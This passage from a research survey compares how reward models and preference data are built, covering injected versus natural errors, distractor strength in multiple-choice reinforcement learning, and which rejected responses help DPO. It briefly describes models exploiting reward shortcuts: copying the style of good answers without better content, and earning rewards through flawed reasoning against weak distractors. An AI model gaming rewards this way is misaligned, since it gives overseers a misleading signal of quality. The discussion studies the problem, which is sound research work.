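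Some of the gain may come not from cues but from knowledge that the 9-billion-parameter model lacked and that the edited pairs passed on from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did the editing. When the researchers used the open model Gemma-3-27B as the editor instead, the average fell to 85.2%, still above the 82.5% for re-pairing. The editor's quality is therefore less likely to explain the whole gain, but Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the model trained on its edits.

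### When a cue is also a sign of quality

Some of these cues may be legitimate. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred formatted answers about as often as the reward models did, and discouraging formatting moved the reward models away from human judgement. In PRISM, the reward models tended to favour the same models that people did. If one model writes better answers, recognising its style is a reasonable way to guess which answer is better.

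The guess becomes a problem when the cue does not match quality. This can happen when a language model trains against the reward model, because it can copy the style of good answers without improving the content of its own. It can also happen on a hard question where the usually better model is wrong. A reward model that has learned only which model tends to be right has no basis for judging the answer there.

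Removing a cue can therefore make a reward model more useful for training even if the model becomes less accurate on ordinary data, so accuracy on ordinary pairs isn't enough to determine whether the cue was worth keeping. RM-Bench is a better test because it includes pairs where the cue favors the wrong answer, provided the labels are still correct after the style changes.

### Which cue did the model use?

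A higher score after rebalancing doesn't establish whether the model relied on these cues before. Re-pairing responses across prompts changes many features at once and gives the model more practice at checking whether a response is on the right subject, and either could raise accuracy. The effects vary between studies. In *RRM*, the method improved safety scores and lowered reasoning scores, while in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments with the same base model it did the reverse. The training data differed, so the reward models may have learned different cues, or the differences may be partly due to chance.

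In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from a response. They expected this to be easier when the response was relevant to the prompt. When the decoder compared a chosen response with a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the style, it favoured the original 87.7% of the time. When it compared chosen and rejected responses, it did no better than chance at identifying the chosen one. Yet adding the decoder's score to a reward model's training loss raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. The researchers interpret this gain as a sign that the decoder helps the reward model ignore style, but the gain alone doesn't identify which features of style the model had relied on.

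The planted prefix is the clearest case, because the researchers put the cue into the training data themselves and assigned it at random in the test. But they attached it to existing preference pairs, and it wasn't a pattern that any generator produced naturally. The pairs in *More is Less*, by contrast, contain the natural differences between GPT-4o's writing and a smaller model's, but nobody has shown which of those differences the trained models used.

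A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could remove one difference at a time from the GPT-4o pairs, train a model on each version, and test whether it still favours that feature in pairs where the feature is unrelated to which answer is right. Wang and colleagues removed differences in length, formatting and relevance, but only from pairs whose chosen responses came from the original dataset, not from GPT-4o. They also measured only how often the trained models complied with harmful requests, which a model might do even if it had stopped relying on length.

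## Injected errors and the errors models really make

A wrong answer can be free of surface cues and still contain a mistake that no model would make. An injected error is a mistake that someone deliberately adds to a correct answer, while a natural error is one that a model makes when asked for a correct answer. Injected errors are representative of a model if they match its natural errors in kind, frequency and location.

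Let p(e | c) be the probability that the model makes error e at point c, where c includes the question and everything the model has written so far. Let q(e | c) be the probability that the injector puts the same error there. The injected errors are representative if q is close to p at every point. Researchers often settle for coverage, which requires only that the injector sometimes produces each error the model makes, or for matching overall frequencies, so that if a fifth of the model's errors are dropped minus signs, a fifth of the injected ones are too. An injector can meet both standards and still put most of its errors in places where the model never goes wrong.

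A program might change "thiamine" to "niacin" in an answer about beriberi. The result is plausible and may contain no artifact, but it isn't representative of the errors of the model in training if that model always names thiamine and gets only the dose for infants wrong. Conversely, a small model's rambling answer about vitamin C is a natural error of that model, even if nobody would believe it and its length shows that it's the wrong answer. Teachers who take distractors from students' own mistakes are trying to make them representative of those students.

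### An attempt to teach self-correction

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether injected errors could teach a model to notice and fix its own mistakes. They used three small models (Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2), each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and completing 4×4 Sudoku puzzles that can be solved by repeatedly filling a cell that has only one possible number.

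Each model had two versions for each task. One was trained only on correct worked solutions. In the other's training data, 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each injection added a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before a correct step. In one example, the solution adds 9,872 and 86,380, and the injected step carries an extra 1, which changes the sum from 96,252 to 106,252. The training loss left out the wrong step, so the model learned to react to the mistake without learning to make it.

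The researchers designed the injector after studying the errors trained models made. For multiplication, half of the injected errors in addition steps were wrong carries. The rest changed one or two digits or moved the result by up to 10 or 100. For Sudoku, half were illegal moves and half were moves in cells the solver couldn't yet fill with certainty.

They then measured how well the injector covered models' real mistakes in multiplication. They took 100 faulty solutions from each model trained only on correct work, cut each one off just before its first mistake, and had the injector produce 10,000 wrong steps for that point. These steps included the model's exact mistake 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. In 70% of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions, the injector produced the exact mistake more than 15% of the time.

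Finally, the models trained on injected errors received partial solutions that ended in a mistake. A model counted as recognising the mistake if its next step flagged one. The natural errors came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
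| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition also fell sharply in three of the combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen2.5 on multiplication, but the share of errors it corrected still fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

The training also did little to improve final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

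### Why covering the errors was not enough

The coverage test took steps where the model had already made a mistake and checked whether the injector could produce the same mistake there. It didn't measure how often the injector would place an error at those steps. In training, the injector placed its errors at random, whereas a model's natural errors depend on the numbers in the current step and the work so far.

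Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and goes wrong only at the ninth step, where it drops a carry. An injector that drops a carry at a random step makes the right kind of error, but nine times in ten it does so at a step the model would have got right. The model can catch those errors by redoing the step. Redoing the ninth step gives the same wrong result, so the model misses the error. This would explain why the models sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it.

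The difficulty of checking can't fully explain the gap between how well models recognize injected errors and how well they recognize their own. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen2.5's recognition fell further on Sudoku than on multiplication. They also tried more complex rules for placing the errors, but correction didn't improve. They conclude that the injected errors didn't match the context-dependent errors the models were prone to, but they don't identify which features of the context matter. A direct test would train the same models on their own natural errors, with the same announcement and correction, and measure whether the gap closes.

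The results don't carry over directly to reward models, which usually score responses that another model wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that language models often miss errors in their own output that they catch when the errors appear to come from someone else. Its measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across models. A reward model might therefore catch many errors that Wu and colleagues' models missed. The gap between injected and natural errors is more worrying. The blind spot alone doesn't explain that gap, because both kinds of error appeared in the model's own work in that experiment.

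### Earlier results from checking summaries

Researchers had already run into this problem with models that check summaries for factual mistakes. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) had no large collection of labelled mistakes for *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, so they made one with rules. They took sentences from news articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed "not", changing "Snow was predicted" to "Snow wasn't predicted", for example. They chose the rules after studying the errors of real summarisation models, and they trained a checker, FactCC, on about a million examples.

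FactCC, a model trained on rule-made errors, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences) of 74% on 503 sentences from real machine-written summaries. Guessing would give 50%. The same kind of model trained on existing datasets for natural language inference or fact-checking scored about 52%, so the rule-made errors were much more useful for training than examples people had written for related tasks. Most of FactCC's failures involved common-sense mistakes, which people spot easily but are hard to produce with a rule.

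Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, showed how much this success depended on the summaries. They trained checkers on rule-made errors like FactCC's, and on a paraphrasing model's tenth-best rewordings of summaries, which are more likely to contain mistakes than its best ones. They also trained checkers on 2,000 real, human-labeled summaries from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The table gives balanced accuracy, with ranges across checker designs.

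| Test data | Trained on rule-made errors | Trained on the paraphraser's errors | Trained on labelled XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic errors of the same kind | Over 90% | Over 90% | – |
| Real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 72–77% | 64–72% | At most 56% |
| Real XSum summaries | 51–54% | 52–54% | 66–79% |

The summarisation models made different mistakes on the two kinds of articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, they mostly garbled events while shortening or merging sentences. One summary had two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. On XSum articles, 60% of the errors added information that wasn't in the article.

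The paraphraser's errors were natural in that nobody had told it to make them, but paraphrasing is a different task from summarisation. The labelled XSum errors came from real summarisation models and still didn't prepare a checker for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Errors can only be representative of a particular model doing a particular task, so calling a dataset "natural" doesn't show that its errors are like the ones a checker will need to catch.

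### Inserted bugs

Bug detectors showed a similar drop. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model to find places where a program uses the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on bugs they had injected at random. When they replaced these with real bugs from GitHub, its recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56 percentage points and its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) fell by 7. Precision fell much further, to 3%, when they also added enough correct code to make bugs as rare as they are in practice.

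To fix this, they trained the detector first on about 150,000 injected bugs and then on a few hundred real ones among a large amount of correct code. Leaving out either stage gave worse results. Training on injected bugs therefore helped the detector find real ones, even though its success on injected bugs was a poor measure of how well it worked.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a language model that writes critiques of code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one, and asked them to pick bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train the critic.

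Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The researchers suspect this is because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to look for. On code with natural bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. But CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

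The inserted bugs were hard to spot and had no obvious artifacts. When the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, small models struggled. Yet the researchers describe the inserted bugs as quite different from the errors language models normally make. They were more severe, on average, than the natural bugs in the test set, and harder for people to catch.

Part of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the natural bugs. They used only bugs that a contractor had already noticed, which left out those that people tend to miss. A collection of real errors can therefore be unrepresentative too.

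### Testing on both kinds of error

Some recent benchmarks include injected and natural errors side by side. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, study language models that turn a planning problem in words, such as scheduling deliveries, into a mathematical model and a program that solves it. They built three test sets:

- 484 correct solutions, to measure false alarms.
- 1,266 solutions with one injected error each, to measure whether a detector names the right error.
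- 6,292 real outputs, from 13 language models attempting all 484 problems, to measure detection of natural errors.

The researchers tested OptArgus, which sends each case to specialised checkers and combines their findings, against a simpler detector that reads everything in one pass. OptArgus raised no alarm on 85% of the correct solutions, compared with 48% for the simpler detector. Its first diagnosis named the exact type of injected error 40% of the time, compared with 34%. On natural errors, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62, compared with 0.52. OptArgus therefore did better on all three sets, but these figures can't show how much harder natural errors are to detect, because the researchers used different measures for the injected and natural sets.

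The natural outputs also show why a balanced set of injected errors can mislead. The researchers' classification has 18 types of error in the objective (what the program tries to maximise or minimise) and 18 in the variables, but 92 of the natural outputs had an objective error, while 1,126 had a variable error. Suppose a detector finds 90% of objective errors and 50% of variable errors. It would find 70% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but 53% in a test with the natural proportions.

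Developers can correct for this by weighting the results for each error type by how often that type occurs in a labelled sample of natural errors. This assumes that injected errors are as easy to detect as natural errors of the same type, but Wu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that.

### How much of the training carries over

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used injected errors for both training and testing in *FormalRx*. The paper covers translating mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can look right but mean something else. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0.

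The researchers reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations and sorted the errors into 28 types. They had Claude Sonnet 4 inject errors of each applicable type into correct translations and discarded any result that Lean couldn't process. The same model then classified the remaining errors again. Of 56,673 altered statements, 52,521 passed this second check. People examined 200 of them and found that 98% were correctly labelled.

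The trained 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.88 for spotting faulty translations in the injected test set. On two sets of natural errors, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA, it scored 0.60 and 0.50. These scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on how many of the statements are faulty. If the share of faulty statements is s, a model that calls everything faulty scores

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

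A checker that labels every statement faulty gets an F1 score of 0.86 on the injected set, where about three quarters of the statements are faulty, and 0.50 on ConsistencyCheck, where about a third are. Balanced accuracy removes this effect of the share of faulty statements. The figures below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for the Qwen3 models before and after their training.

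| Test set | Errors | 1.7B model, before | 1.7B model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-Test | Injected | 53% | 81% | 61% | 83% |
| ConsistencyCheck | Natural | 58% | 67% | 66% | 69% |
| EPLA | Natural | 55% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 22 points on injected errors, but by only 3 points on one natural set and not at all on the other. The smaller model gained about 10 points on both natural sets, so training on injected errors did help it with natural ones. The test sets also differ in their mathematics and in the quality of their labels, and Wang and colleagues warn that EPLA's source data has known faults. The difference between injected and natural errors may therefore not fully explain the smaller gains on natural errors.

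*HalluPeer* (2026), which trains models to detect false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, reports a more encouraging result. Detectors trained on errors injected by one language model did almost as well on errors injected by two others, which suggests that they weren't relying on patterns specific to the first model. But all three models injected errors from the same list of types, so the result isn't evidence that the errors were representative of the ones models really make.

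The researchers tested detectors on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had found 20 false claims. The best detector caught all 20, but it also raised about 250 false alarms, on 22% of the other reviews, so only around one in fourteen of its warnings was correct. With only 20 cases, the perfect score is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%.

### What injection offers in return

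Injected errors remain popular because the person who injects an error knows where it is and what the correct version was. Finding this out for natural errors takes a lot of work. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents entirely from real successes and failures, reasoning that a judge should be tested on what it will face. Three people labelled each of its 1,019 recordings, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The labelling, the review and a recheck of the hardest cases took about 800 hours in total.

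Knowing where an error is can also make training more effective. With the 2,000 labelled XSum summaries, Goyal and Durrett's checker reached 79% when it learned which words were wrong, compared with 66% for one that learned only whether the whole summary was wrong. The two checkers also differed in design, but a version of the first without the word labels reached only 71%. People had marked the wrong words by hand, whereas an injector automatically records where it puts each error.

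By choosing which errors to inject, developers can test rare but serious mistakes that might not turn up in thousands of ordinary responses. They can also change one thing at a time. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents must demonstrate that a reported bug is real, injects new bugs into existing projects and then varies the surrounding code while keeping the failure the same. This lets its developers study how the context affects an agent's success, which is hard to do with a collection of past bugs. New bugs are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

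These advantages depend on the injected error making the answer wrong. Swapping "thiamine" for "vitamin B1" would not, because they are the same vitamin. A failing test can confirm an error in code, but someone usually has to read ordinary prose to confirm one.

### Letting models make the mistakes

Asking a language model for realistic errors doesn't reliably produce them. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. *BugPilot* (2025) similarly reports that the bugs coding agents introduced on request lacked variety and were usually much simpler than real ones.

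They had more success asking the agent to add a new feature to a program. Whenever the addition broke one of the program's existing tests, they kept the result as a bug. The agent had made the mistake while trying to do something else, as programmers often do, and the failing test still confirmed the mistake. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses an agent's failures even more directly. One agent injects bugs, another tries to repair them, and the failed repairs become new bugs for the second agent to solve.

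Both methods keep the label reliable but give up control over the type of error. They also rely on tests to detect mistakes, so they miss any bug the tests don't cover. The bugs they find don't necessarily represent another agent's errors, or the same agent's errors on a different task.

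## How hard and how close the wrong answer should be

A model's own mistakes are by definition representative of it, but they may not be the best ones to train it on. Teachers want distractors that their students are likely to choose, which suggests that developers should look for wrong answers that the model being trained is likely to choose. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on this. In one, models learned badly when they were unlikely to choose the wrong options. In another, models learned more from the failures of much smaller models than from their own. The results conflict partly because researchers use "hard" to mean several different things.

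### Three meanings of a hard wrong answer

A wrong answer can be hard in three senses. It may be almost as good as the right answer (a small quality gap), it may be hard for a particular reward model to score below the right answer (a small reward margin), or the model in training may be likely to write it (a high likelihood). These all differ from item difficulty, which describes how a whole population of judges handles a pair.

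The beriberi answers show that the three do not always change together. In the invented figures below, the chosen response is again "A deficiency of thiamine causes beriberi." The quality gap is the number of points out of 10 that a nutritionist would take off. The likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model in training gives to the tokens of the rejected answer.

| Rejected answer | Quality gap | Reward margin | Likelihood per token |
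|---|---|---|---|
| "A deficiency of vitamin B1 causes beriberi." | 0 | 1.2 | 70% |
| "Beriberi results from a lack of vitamin C, which keeps the gums and blood vessels healthy." | 9 | −0.4 | 55% |
| "A deficiency of niacin causes beriberi." | 9 | 1.5 | 85% |
| "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | 10 | 6.0 | 20% |

Vitamin B1, which is correct, is the hardest answer by quality gap. Vitamin C is the hardest by reward margin because this reward model favours long answers. Niacin is the hardest by likelihood because this language model tends to confuse the two B vitamins. A developer who asks for "the hardest negatives" could therefore get a mislabelled pair, a pair that exposes a length bias, or a mistake the language model makes.

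In DPO, the reward margin can't rank the pairs at the start of training, because the model is still identical to the reference model. Every pair therefore has a margin of zero and the same weight in the loss. The margins and weights begin to differ only as training changes the model.

### Tempting options in multiple-choice training

The case for tempting wrong answers comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, trained models on multiple-choice questions. The model reasons about a question, picks an option, and gets a reward of 1 if the option is correct. It can also earn the reward with bad reasoning, by guessing or by ruling out silly options. They write the chance of this as

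P(right option, given flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model leans towards the right option for other reasons, such as weak distractors. Suppose λ is 0.5. If the distractors for the beriberi question are granite, cotton and petrol, s might be 0.9, and flawed reasoning earns the reward 58% of the time. If they are niacin, vitamin C and vitamin K, s might be 0.3, and flawed reasoning earns it 28% of the time. Adding six more implausible options to the first set would lower the 58% only to 50%.

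To measure a distractor's strength, Guo and colleagues have a model answer the question eight times:

strength = times the model picked this distractor / times it picked any wrong option

If the model picks thiamine four times, niacin three times and vitamin C once, niacin has a strength of 0.75, vitamin C 0.25 and vitamin K 0. When the model makes no mistakes, every distractor gets 0. The measure doesn't reflect how often the model is wrong, so a distractor picked just once in eight attempts has a strength of 1 if that was the model's only mistake.

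They then took 8,004 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and kept only the correct answer and one distractor for each. After training each model on these two-option questions, they tested it on 1,413 other questions with all ten options.

| Distractor kept for training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 39.87% | 49.36% |
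| Picked at random | 46.66% | 52.44% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 46.98% | 53.22% |
| Strongest for the other model in the table | 46.94% | 52.25% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model | 46.41% | 51.13% |

Weak distractors were clearly harmful. Models trained on them soon answered many questions correctly in all eight attempts and wrote shorter explanations. This kind of training works by comparing attempts, so a model learns nothing from a question once every attempt gets the same reward.

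The evidence for choosing the strongest distractor is much weaker. The strongest distractor beat a random one by only 0.3 and 0.8 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Guo and colleagues also conclude that distractors work best when they tempt the model being trained rather than another model. The order of the scores fits this conclusion, but most of the differences are again small. The experiment therefore gives more support for avoiding options that the model never picks than for choosing the most tempting one.

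The number of options had a separate effect. On two-option questions, Llama scored 80.3% after training on two options and 77.0% after training on ten. On ten-option questions, it scored 52.4% after training on two options and 58.6% after training on ten. Models trained on two options also picked A and B too often when given ten options.

### Replacing weak options round by round

Guo and colleagues turned the strength measure into a procedure called iterative distractor curation. It keeps the question and the key and changes only the distractors:

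1. The model in training answers the question eight times, and the procedure sets aside every distractor it never picked.
2. A second model writes candidates for the empty places, and those that the first model picks at least once stay.
3. When all the places are full, the second model proposes a replacement for the weakest distractor. The replacement stays if it is stronger.
4. After seven rounds, the procedure selects the version with the most working distractors and, among those, the one that the model gets right least often.

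They applied it to MedQA, a set of four-option medical questions, and tested the trained models on five medical benchmarks. Qwen2-7B averaged 39.4% before training, 40.9% after training on the original options and 42.6% after training on the curated ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.6%, 49.5% and 51.9%. Training on the curated options raised the averages by 1.7 and 2.5 points, respectively, over training on the original ones. It also beat removing the options and asking for a short answer, which averaged 40.8% and 50.5%.

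Repeat runs with three random seeds don't confirm the size of the gain, because the averages listed for ordinary training, 39.3% and 48.6%, match those of the untrained models.

For more direct evidence, DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether each response reached the right option through flawed reasoning, and people checked its verdicts. The share of such responses fell from 0.260 with weak distractors to 0.110 with curated ones. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that is wrong more often earns fewer rewards, whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. Increasing the number of options from two to ten cut the share by a similar amount, from 0.241 to 0.095.

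Using a stronger model to write the distractors didn't consistently help. Llama averaged 52.5% with its own distractors and 51.9% with those written by GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times as large. For Qwen2-7B, the averages were 42.4% and 41.6%.

Estimates of a distractor's strength can be unreliable for a single question. In one worked example, about a patient with a heart murmur, the model at first answered correctly every time. After two rounds of filling and two of replacement, the three "new" distractors are word for word the three original ones. Chance may explain this, because a model that picks an option 5% of the time has a 66% probability of not picking it in eight answers. A distractor's appeal may also depend on the other options shown with it.

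### Failures from smaller models

Contrary evidence comes from DPO experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters to write programs. Each model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. It then went through DPO on 24,248 other problems, where the chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests. The rejected program always failed at least one test, and only its source varied.

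The table below gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model on 5,000 new problems. The first column of scores is the average success rate over four sampled attempts, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in those four. The last column is its success rate in a single attempt, always taking the most probable next token.

| Training after the first round of imitation | Average of four | At least one of four | Most probable tokens |
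|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| More imitation of GPT-4o, no rejected responses | 60.9% | 72.7% | 62.5% |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 0.5B model | 62.5% | 73.5% | 64.2% |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 3B model | 62.6% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 7B model | 61.6% | 73.1% | 64.4% |
| DPO, rejected programs from the 14B model before imitation | 59.6% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
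| DPO, rejected programs from the 14B model after imitation | 58.2% | 73.7% | 63.3% |

Using the student model's own failures as rejected responses gave a lower average score over four attempts than using no rejected responses. Cai and colleagues tried 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, and in all of them the smaller model's failures gave a higher average than the student's own. Producing the smaller model's failures also took an estimated 1% to 50% as much compute.

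The model's own failures do better in the other two columns. In the last row, the model solved more problems at least once than it did after further imitation, and its single most probable attempt was also better. Training against its own likely answers may have made its samples more varied, which lowers the average but not the chance that at least one succeeds. For the 72-billion-parameter student, the advantage of smaller models almost vanished in the single-attempt test, where they gave 68.1% to 68.6% and the student's own failures from before imitation gave 68.3%.

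Cai and colleagues also mixed failures from different sources. The 14B student averaged 59.73% with no failures from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 61.58% when they made up a quarter of the data, 62.04% at half, 62.67% at three quarters and 63.28% when they made up all of it. About half the gain came with the first quarter. On the mathematics problem set MATH-500, the 14B student scored 83.2% with a 3B model's failures and 81.3% with its own. The 72B student gained little on MATH-500, perhaps because it already scored above 91%.

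They attribute this to how likely the failed programs are under the student model. After imitation training, the 14B student gave a typical token of its own failed programs a probability of 92%, compared with 68% for failed programs from the 0.5B model. At every student size, sources whose failures were more likely tended to give worse results. The correlations ranged from −0.75 to −0.97, but each rests on only five to eight sources.

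To separate the effect of likelihood from that of the source, they had each source write eight candidates per problem and selected either the less likely or the more likely failures. They kept a problem only if the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5B model as the source, the 14B student averaged 63.1% with the less likely failures, 62.4% with random ones and 61.9% with the more likely ones. The effect was in the same direction for all five sources.

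But this effect was too small to explain the gap between the sources. The least likely failures from the student's pre-imitation version had the same typical token probability as randomly selected failures from the 3B model, about 70%. The first group gave an average of 59.9% and the second 62.9%, so something else about the smaller model's programs must have helped.

### Wrong answers to other problems

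To find out what mattered in the rejected responses, Cai and colleagues damaged them in different ways. They replaced some with gibberish of the same length. They paired others with the wrong problem, renaming the main function to match and checking that the program failed that problem's tests. They also randomly shuffled the tokens of these mismatched programs. The table gives the average of four attempts, using the best smaller source for each student.

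| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, more imitation only | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| Gibberish | 57.4% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Shuffled code from other problems | 57.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Intact code from other problems | 58.6% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Failed attempts at the same problem | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The misplaced programs were failed attempts at other problems, so their mistakes concern those problems rather than this one. Shuffled code contains no reasoning that could go wrong. Yet for every student, misplaced programs kept about half or more of the advantage that real failed attempts had over gibberish. A higher score after training on wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that the model learned where those answers went wrong. Much of the benefit may come from moving away from a weaker programmer's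 general vocabulary and habits.

The particular errors may still matter, since putting the failures back with their own problems added between 0.3 and 1.2 points for the three larger students. Shuffled code's gains over gibberish are also small, at 0.5 to 0.7 points, and scores for the 14B student trained on its own pre-imitation failures varied by about 0.3 points between runs on slightly different sets of problems. But the consistent order across four students makes chance a less likely explanation.

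*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method. It describes training an 8-billion-parameter student with DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's solutions to mathematics problems. The trained student scored 57.26% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong, 57.09% when both were wrong, 56.72% when both were right, and 56.63% when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Reversing which solution was correct lowered the score by only 0.6 points, so the student must have learned mostly from other differences between the solutions, or learned very little from the pairs.

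A language model can improve by moving away from a weak generator's habits, since the programs passed more tests. Learning the same thing would be less useful to a reward model, which has to compare two programs that may both have those habits.

Cai and colleagues use a small example to explain why a near miss can teach less than a cruder mistake. The task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest but never goes below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. Describe each program by two features, the first being 1 for picking the largest number and −1 for the smallest, and the second being 1 if it has the zero limit:

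| Program | Features | Correct program minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | – |
| Returns the smallest number | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Returns the largest number or zero | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

In their simplified version of DPO, the first training step moves the model along the difference in the last column. The crude mistake trains the model to pick the largest number. The near miss shares that feature with the correct program, so the feature cancels out and the pair trains the model only to avoid the zero limit. Which pair is more useful depends on what the student still gets wrong. Because these first steps add up, a mixture of two sources should have an effect between those of the two sources alone, which agrees with the steady rise in the mixing experiment.

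### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

If near misses can be poor training examples, developers might do better to widen the quality gap. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Training it to imitate three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average was 1.1. When the chosen and rejected responses both had three headings, it was 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

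The model had evidently learned to add headings, and it used far more of them than anything in the data. Such extrapolation is useful if the model has learned to be more accurate. But this result is also the clearest example of how a model could exaggerate an artifact, since a difference of one heading was enough to cause it.

With ordinary responses the effects were much smaller. Geng and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own responses to those of its 3-billion-parameter relative raised the average to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2 and training it to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7. In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with chosen responses from a 3B model and rejected ones from a 1.5B model. It matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same starting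 point with responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. The chosen responses needed to be only about as good as those of the model being trained. Beyond that, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also paired a large model with a small one. In a second set of pairs, which GPT had judged, they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses. The resulting pairs worked significantly better than the preference data for the previous generation of models. They combined the two sets because each improved different skills.

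The unfiltered pairs had a length bias, so response length was controlled during DPO. This made the model's answers shorter but lowered its benchmark scores at that stage. After the reinforcement learning that followed, the model with length control did better than the one without it. Judging the pairs by the scores right after DPO would therefore have led a developer to keep the bias.

A wide quality gap usually requires two different generators, whose responses carry cues that tell them apart. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on pairs from one larger and one smaller model, and its average over four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points. It gained 4.8 points from data in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. The two-model pairs were easier to distinguish during training, with larger reward margins and about 27% higher accuracy at telling chosen from rejected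 responses, but the model learned little that was useful from them.

Using more generators helped, even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and drew each pair from two different tiers. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B, but Mistral 7B did not improve. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng's team, who also used one larger and one smaller model. The two studies used different students, prompts and generators, and no experiment has shown which of these differences matters.

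### Pairs with almost equal ratings

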